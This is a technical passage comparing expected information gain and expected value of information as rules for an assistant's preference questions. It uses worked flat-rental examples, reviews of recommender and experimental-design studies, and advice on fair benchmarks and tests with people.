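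A wrong model of the user's answers can do more damage, and EIG doesn't protect against it. Suppose the assistant believes that answers about quiet are right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. It expects the question to give 0.358 bits and to be worth 0.10 points. When the user says "quiet", it puts the probability that B is better at 0.692 and rents B, but the correct probability is 0.368. Asking therefore loses 0.10 points on average (0.14 − 0.24 = −0.10), so the user would be better off if the assistant asked nothing. This happens whichever rule picked the question, because the assistant uses the same faulty model to interpret the answer.

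EIG doesn't use the option list or the utilities to choose questions, so the answers it collects can remain useful after someone corrects the list or the scale. But the assistant still needs both to pick a flat, so an error in either can still affect the final choice.

The designer can at least check the answer model easily. If errors are independent, users who answer with 90% accuracy should give matching answers to two questions about the same preference 82% of the time, compared with 58% at 70% accuracy. The designer could soon tell from records of past users which is closer. But if people tend to repeat their mistakes, their answers will match more often than they are right, and the check will make the answers look too reliable.

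## How to test which rule serves a system better

With two or three flats and a simple belief, the assistant can calculate exactly what each question is worth. A system with thousands of items can search only some of the possible questions, and it has to approximate its belief and ask several questions in a row. Each of these differences can change which rule does better, so the designer has to run both rules on the same users and compare the results. The result depends heavily on what the designer measures.

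### Each rule wins on its own score

Suppose the assistant has time for one question. It can ask about quiet and commuting, which the user answers correctly 90% of the time, or about the kitchen that flats A and B share, which the user answers truthfully. EIG selects the kitchen question (3 bits against 0.358), and EVOI selects the question about quiet and commuting (0.10 points against 0). The designer tests both rules on many simulated users, along with two baselines, one that asks a random question and one that asks nothing. The table gives the average results. The squared error is the sum for two estimates, the kitchen's worth and B's lead over A. In the last column, flat F, which has no such kitchen and is worth 3 points to everyone, comes on the market after the user has stopped answering.

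| Rule | Entropy left (bits) | Squared error | Regret (points) | Regret if F turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.722 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| EVOI | 3.364 | 5.55 | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| Random question | 2.04 | 3.09 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| No question | 3.722 | 5.89 | 0.20 | 0.875 |

A designer who measures only errors in the parameters will conclude that EIG is far better than EVOI, and that even random questions beat EVOI. If the designer measures only regret instead, both EVOI and random questions beat EIG.

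When the model is correct and the system asks only one question, no experiment is needed to show which rule does best on expected entropy or expected regret. The expected entropy after the question is the entropy before it minus the expected information gain (EIG), so maximising EIG leaves the least entropy. The expected regret after the question is the regret before it minus the expected value of information (EVOI), so maximising EVOI leaves the least regret. EIG doesn't exactly minimise squared error, but squared error, like entropy, includes parameters that don't affect the choice.

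A test is informative only if its result isn't settled in advance. With several questions, for example, the one-question EVOI rule can lose on regret, as it did in the earlier example with four extra flats, where choosing by EIG gained 0.097 points and choosing by EVOI gained nothing.

The result on regret reverses in the last column because the user's answer about the kitchen now decides between F and the others. A designer could favour either rule by choosing which flat to add, so any later options in the test should come from the catalogue the system will use.

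### What a fair comparison holds fixed

1. Both rules start from the same prior and use the same answer model.
2. Both choose from the same candidate questions and search them equally hard. If one rule gets the best of 100 random questions and the other gets the best of every possible pair, the test is partly a comparison of search methods.
3. After the last answer, the system makes its final choice in the same way under both rules.
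4. Both get the same number of questions. The designer should record regret and parameter error after every question, since a rule that is ahead after two may be behind after ten, and should report computing time separately.
5. Random questions and no questions at all serve as baselines.
6. In at least one version of the test, the simulated users answer differently from what the system's model predicts.

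The two baselines matter most in the version with unexpected answers. In the earlier case, where the assistant expects answers about quiet to be 90% accurate but they are 70% accurate, the EVOI rule's regret is 0.30 points instead of 0.10. EIG asks about the kitchen, so its regret stays at 0.20, lower than EVOI's. But asking nothing also has a regret of 0.20, so EIG did better only because its question did no harm.

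The test also needs enough users. In the flats example, each user's regret is either 0 or 1, and the difference in regret between the two rules has a standard deviation of 0.5 points per user. With 80 simulated users, the standard error of the average difference is 0.056, so the measured difference could easily be near zero even if the true difference is 0.10. With 3,000 users, the standard error is 0.009.

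### Recommender systems

*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison of the two rules for preference questions. A soft attribute is a property, such as "funny" or "thought-provoking", that no catalogue records as a fact. The system learns what these words mean from users' tags for items. It can show the user five items and ask which they prefer, ask whether they would like something funnier or less funny than these, or combine the two questions.

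Biyik and colleagues compared EVOI with mutual information and answer entropy in a simulator with 10,000 items and 25 hidden attributes, five of which users could tag. They used 16 simulated users with five runs each, and the system asked 20 questions per run. Every rule chose from 100 random candidate questions. They measured how closely the system's estimate of the user's weights pointed in the same direction as the true weights, and how well its top five items matched the true top five. EVOI did better than the other two rules, and its recommendations were better at every stage of the conversation. The paper shows the gap only as curves on a graph and doesn't give its size in numbers.

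This is evidence for EVOI, but there are several reasons not to rely on it heavily. One is that the entropy rule in this test isn't EIG. It scores a question by the entropy of its answer, without subtracting the part that comes from noise. For the question about quiet, that entropy is 0.958 bits if the answer is right 70% of the time and 0.722 bits if it is always right, so the rule would score the unreliable version higher, even though its answer gives only 0.077 bits of information.

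Mutual information is the fairer baseline. Here it measures what the answer reveals about the direction of the user's weights, ignoring their overall size. When utility is a weighted sum, only the direction affects which item is best, so this baseline is slightly more relevant to the decision than plain EIG. However, as described, the system chooses the question that minimises mutual information, which would be the least informative one. This is probably an error in the text, since the stated purpose is the opposite. If the program also minimised mutual information, the result would not be evidence about information gain.

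Biyik and colleagues also added each question's score, under the rule being tested, to the expected utility of the five items on display, with equal weight on each. This doesn't treat the rules equally, because information and utility have different units. Measuring information in bits instead of nats would multiply the information scores by 1.44 and leave EVOI unchanged. They also chose the equal weights after a trial that used only EVOI. A fairer test would tune the weights separately for each rule or leave out the items on display.

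Other parts of the system made a large difference too:

- Searching for the items and the attribute together improved the top-five score by 10–15% over two simpler ways of building a question.
- On real film ratings from the MovieLens website, combined questions improved it by 10–20% over asking only which film the user preferred.
- Allowing for uncertainty about what the attribute words mean improved it by 10–15% in the simulator and by up to 10–20% on MovieLens.

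The test of uncertain meanings is a useful example of misspecified answers. The simulated user's sense of "funny" differed somewhat from the one the system had learned, and a system that treated the learned meaning as certain became overconfident. But all these runs chose questions by expected value of information (EVOI), so they don't show whether information gain would have done better or worse.

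Vendrov and colleagues' experiments compare ways of finding questions with a high expected value of information (EVOI), but they don't include an information-gain rule. They do track regret over whole conversations, and the results show how far EVOI calculated for one question at a time is from ideal.

A test that stops after one question can pick the wrong method. In one experiment, the system recommended one of 1,682 MovieLens films and asked users to choose between pairs. Regret started just below 0.3. Searching every pair for the one with the highest EVOI brought regret down to 0.03 in six questions. A much simpler method took five. It draws two possible users at random from the current belief and asks the real user to compare those two users' favourite films, without calculating EVOI. The exhaustive search reduced regret the most over the first two questions but then lost its lead, and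 Vendrov and colleagues think this is likely because it looks only one question ahead. Another method, which considered only the five films with the highest expected utility, did very well on the first question but needed nine questions to reach 0.03.

The method of searching for a good pair also mattered. With 5,000 artificial items, the gradient method described earlier took five questions to reduce regret from 10.45 to 1, while three other search methods took seven.

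In *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, Martin, Boutilier and colleagues compute EVOI without an explicit belief about the user's weights. They train a neural network on past conversations to predict the user's next answer and the utility of the final recommendation, then calculate EVOI from these predictions. The system asks yes/no questions such as "Do you like science fiction movies?" On film and music data, with 3,000 simulated conversations for each method, the learned version usually did at least as well as EVOI based on an explicit belief and took less time. The other baseline was random questions, so this study doesn't compare EVOI with information gain either.

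Its simulated users can quit, a realistic behavior that most tests leave out. Before each of up to ten answers, a user has a 10% chance of quitting, so users give about 5.9 answers on average and only 35% give all ten. Quitting hurts a rule more if its questions help only in combination. In the flats example, one 90% answer about quiet is worth 0.10 points, and the chance of quitting lowers this by 10%. Two 70% answers are worth 0.026 points together and nothing separately, and the chance of quitting lowers this by 19%.

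Learned predictions can also make the comparison unfair. Martin and colleagues trained their network on conversations with randomly chosen questions, and they note that a working system's records would cover fewer of the possible questions. If those records came from a system that used EVOI, the network would probably be best at predicting answers to the kind of question EVOI chooses, which would put information gain at a disadvantage.

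### Plans for a series of measurements

Researchers in experimental design have compared the two aims more thoroughly, although the unknowns in their tests are physical quantities, not preferences. Rossa and colleagues train two neural networks, one that chooses measurements and one that makes the final estimate, to minimise the loss of that estimate. They compare this with DAD and ALINE, two existing methods that train the first network to maximise information gain. They train the final estimator on the same loss in every case, so the methods that maximise information aren't put at a disadvantage by a poor final estimator.

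The table covers three tasks. In the first, the system chooses 30 places to measure a signal and then estimates the positions of two sources. In the other two, it applies forces to a pendulum and estimates its physical properties. Each cell gives the final error, followed in brackets by a lower bound on the information gathered.

| Task and loss | Trained for the loss | DAD | ALINE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
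| Two sources, squared error (hundredths) | 0.55 (11.6) | 5.6 (12.9) | 0.21 (14.8) | 22.4 (8.3) |
| Single pendulum, weighted squared error (thousandths) | 3.5 (3.3) | 4.4 (3.8) | 7.1 (2.2) | 12.6 (1.4) |
| Double pendulum, squared error (ten-thousandths) | 1.1 (10.7) | 2.1 (11.4) | 11.2 (9.3) | 20.0 (8.3) |

In every row, the method trained for the loss had a smaller error than DAD, even though it appears to have gathered less information. (For the double pendulum, the information ranges overlap.) This is what should happen if some of the information DAD gathers is irrelevant to the estimate.

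ALINE is the exception in the first row. It maximises information gain and still has the smallest squared error, though it took about two and a half times as much computing time as the loss-trained method. Rossa and colleagues suggest that ALINE does well because it is rewarded after each measurement during training, whereas their method is rewarded only at the end.

A second exception makes all these gaps harder to interpret. When they trained their method on a loss that rewards very precise estimates of the two sources, it gathered more information than either DAD or ALINE, with a lower bound of 17.1. No other method could have gathered more information than a network trained perfectly to maximise information gain, so DAD and ALINE must have been imperfectly trained. Some of their disadvantage on the final loss may come from that rather than from their training objective.

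Another task, recognising handwritten digits, helps separate these two causes. The system views five small patches of an image, choosing the location of each, and then names the digit. Rossa and colleagues trained their method on log loss for the digit, which is equivalent to maximising information about the digit. iDAD, a method related to DAD, also maximises information about the digit, but DAD itself maximises information about the whole image.

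| Method | Target | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the loss | The digit | 97.4% |
| iDAD | The digit | 95.1% |
| DAD | The whole image | 81.8% |
| Random patches | None | 71.4% |

The first two methods have equivalent goals, so the difference of 2.3 percentage points between them must come from how they were trained. DAD and iDAD differ by 13.3 points. They also use different training methods, but most of this gap probably comes from the target, because much of the information about an image concerns details, such as stroke thickness, that don't help identify the digit.

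A plan trained for one loss may do worse if the loss later changes. On the single pendulum, the plan trained for weighted error had an ordinary squared error of 0.0098, compared with 0.0073 for DAD's plan with an estimator trained on the same weighted loss. An assistant's designer faces the same risk if users' answers will later be used for a different decision.

Rossa and colleagues also swapped the final estimators between plans, and the results became much worse because each estimator was adapted to the measurements its own plan tended to produce. To compare the plans apart from their estimators, they applied a common decision procedure to the data from all of them, and the ranking still depended on the loss in the same way. A designer who compares learned methods for choosing questions should run this check too, or a mismatch between the questions and the final decision procedure could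 be mistaken for a bad set of questions.

### Different questions, similar results

Two rules can choose different questions and still serve the user almost equally well. Suppose the assistant can ask whether quiet or the commute matters more and get a truthful answer, which gives 0.722 bits and is worth 0.2 points. It can instead show the user four short descriptions of homes and ask which appeals most. The user's pick always shows correctly whether the kitchen is worth 4 points or more, and shows with 99% accuracy whether quiet or the commute matters more. This gives 1.65 bits and is worth 0.19 points. EIG selects the descriptions and EVOI selects the direct question, but the difference to the user is only 0.01 points.

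*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) reports this kind of flatness in two simulated problems. In each, the system makes one measurement and then solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest safe decision.

| | Epidemic | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| What to choose | The day to count infections | The hour to take a blood sample |
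| Final decision | The cheapest quarantine rates that are 90% likely to control the outbreak | The lowest dose that is 80% likely to meet its targets |
| Choice with the highest EIG | Day 5 | Hour 17 |
| Choices with nearly the lowest cost | About days 7–11 | About hours 15–23 |
| Choice found by searching on cost | Day 10 | Hour 22 |

For the drug, EIG and the search on cost choose sampling times five hours apart, but both times are in the range where the cost is close to its lowest. Sampling at hour 22 or 23 generally has a slightly lower cost than sampling at hour 17 and gives about as much information. For the epidemic, EIG chooses day 5, which is outside the range where the cost is close to its lowest, so the cost is higher than it could be.

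A simpler example from the same study shows where such ranges come from. A sensor has to locate a source, but only the source's vertical position matters to the decision. EIG is highest with the sensor near the centre of the area, but the error in the vertical position is close to its lowest along a broad horizontal band, so moving the sensor along the band makes little difference to the decision. In a related result, Go and colleagues prove that when the constraints on the decision depend on only some directions of θ, reducing uncertainty in the other directions doesn't affect how their method adjusts the measurement.

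The width of the ranges is uncertain because Go and colleagues don't define how close to the minimum a cost must be to count as nearly optimal. When no quarantine rate or dose could satisfy the constraints, they used the average cost of the cases where one could. A measurement that often left the system without a safe option would therefore be scored as no worse than average, which could make the cost curve flatter than it should be. They also represented each posterior with only 40 samples, so a 90% requirement means satisfying the constraints in about 36 of them.

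A designer needs to know how much value is lost by using EIG, not just how often the two rules disagree. Before running full conversations, the designer can take a few hundred typical beliefs, find the question EIG would choose under each, and divide that question's EVOI by the highest EVOI available. The four descriptions score 0.19/0.2, or 95%, and the kitchen question scores zero. If most of the ratios are close to 1, EIG may be good enough, and it usually takes less computation. In the epidemic problem, evaluating the decision for a single candidate day took more than six minutes.

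This check still looks only one question ahead. If the highest available EVOI is zero, the ratio is undefined, and the designer has to compare whole sequences of questions.

### Questions that language models write

An assistant built on a language model can write its own questions, so there is no fixed list of candidates. To compare the rules fairly, the designer should have the model write one set of questions and then score the same set under both. Otherwise, one rule might perform better just because its prompt produced better questions.

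Martin and colleagues describe three examples of researchers scoring such questions by information gain or by value to the decision. Rao and Daumé (2018) trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions, based on the expected value of perfect information, but only for one question at a time. Yu and colleagues (2019) chose questions that minimise entropy to classify what a user wants. Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) had a language model ask about a user's preferences, selecting questions that minimise expected entropy and the expected change in the model. The clarifying assistant described earlier, which weighs the value of asking against the value of acting now, is closest to Rao and Daumé's approach.

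The choice of task can settle the comparison before it starts. Many tests of questioning resemble a guessing game, in which the system has to identify a hidden target. Suppose the target is one of eight equally likely films, and the user answers yes/no questions truthfully:

- "Is it one of these four?" gives 1 bit and raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/8 to 2/8.
- "Is it this one?" gives 0.544 bits and also raises the chance to 2/8.

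If the system earns 1 point for a correct guess, a question that halves the list and a question about a single film have the same EVOI, so the one-question rule ranks them equally. EIG is higher for the question that halves the list, which is the better choice when more questions will follow. Three such questions always identify the film, while three questions about single films leave the system with a 50% chance of guessing it. EIG therefore does well in guessing games, where the only decision is which target to name.

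Now suppose the system has to recommend a film instead. Each of the eight possible users has a different favourite among the eight films, worth 1 point to them, and the other seven are worth nothing. A ninth film is worth 0.9 points to everyone. The system could identify the user's favourite by asking three questions, and recommending it would gain 0.1 points over recommending the ninth film. If we subtract 0.05 points for the user's effort in answering each question, three questions lose 0.15 points, so the system should recommend the ninth film without asking anything. A system that had learned to do well at the guessing game would ask all three.

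A benchmark for assistants should score the recommendation and deduct points for each question. It should also include some cases where the best policy is to ask nothing, because otherwise it can't penalise a system for always asking.

If a test uses the same language model to simulate the user and to predict the user's answers, the predictions will probably be more accurate than they would be for a person. Such a test hides errors in the answer model, and those errors can make a question harmful. Using a different model to simulate the user reduces the problem, though both models may make the same errors about people.

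### Testing on people

None of the recommender experiments above involved people answering the system's questions. In the simulator, Biyik and colleagues generated both the preferences and the answers. In the MovieLens and Amazon experiments, the researchers estimated preferences from real ratings, treated the estimates as the truth and generated the answers from a formula. The prenatal study by Chajewska and colleagues was somewhat more realistic because its utility functions came from real women, but those women didn't answer the system's questions either.

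Simulations like these leave out some ways people could change the ranking. The simulated user's utility is usually a weighted sum of attributes, which is also what the system assumes, so the user can't have a preference the system can't represent. A simulated user also doesn't get bored with questions that seem unrelated to the task, such as which football club they support. Its preferences don't change because of the questions, whereas a person who is asked several times about noise may start to care about it more. Biyik and colleagues say that experiments with real users are still needed.

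Regret is harder to measure with people, because nobody can look up their true utility. When there are few options, the designer can ask each person to inspect and rate them all after the conversation. Regret is then the highest rating minus the rating of the recommended option. With a large catalogue, the designer can show each person the two rules' recommendations side by side, without labels, and ask which is better.

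In the side-by-side test, each person answers both sets of questions. Asking one set first could influence the answers to the other, so the designer can alternate between the two sets, starting with a randomly chosen rule. The system keeps a separate belief for each rule and updates it only on the answers to that rule's questions. If a question changes what the person wants, the change affects the judgement of both recommendations.

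Only people who get different recommendations from the two rules can help show which rule is better. In the first example of this section, EIG always leads to flat A, while EVOI leads to B when the user answers "quiet", which happens 26% of the time. B is the better flat for 69% of these users. To have an 80% chance of detecting this preference at the usual 5% significance level, the designer would need about 51 people whose recommendations differ, and so about 200 people in all. If the two rules nearly always recommended the same thing, the comparison would need far more people.

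The side-by-side test can't show which rule makes people quit, since everyone gets both sets of questions. To find out, the designer would need to assign other users to one of the rules at random and record how long they take to answer and how many leave before the end.
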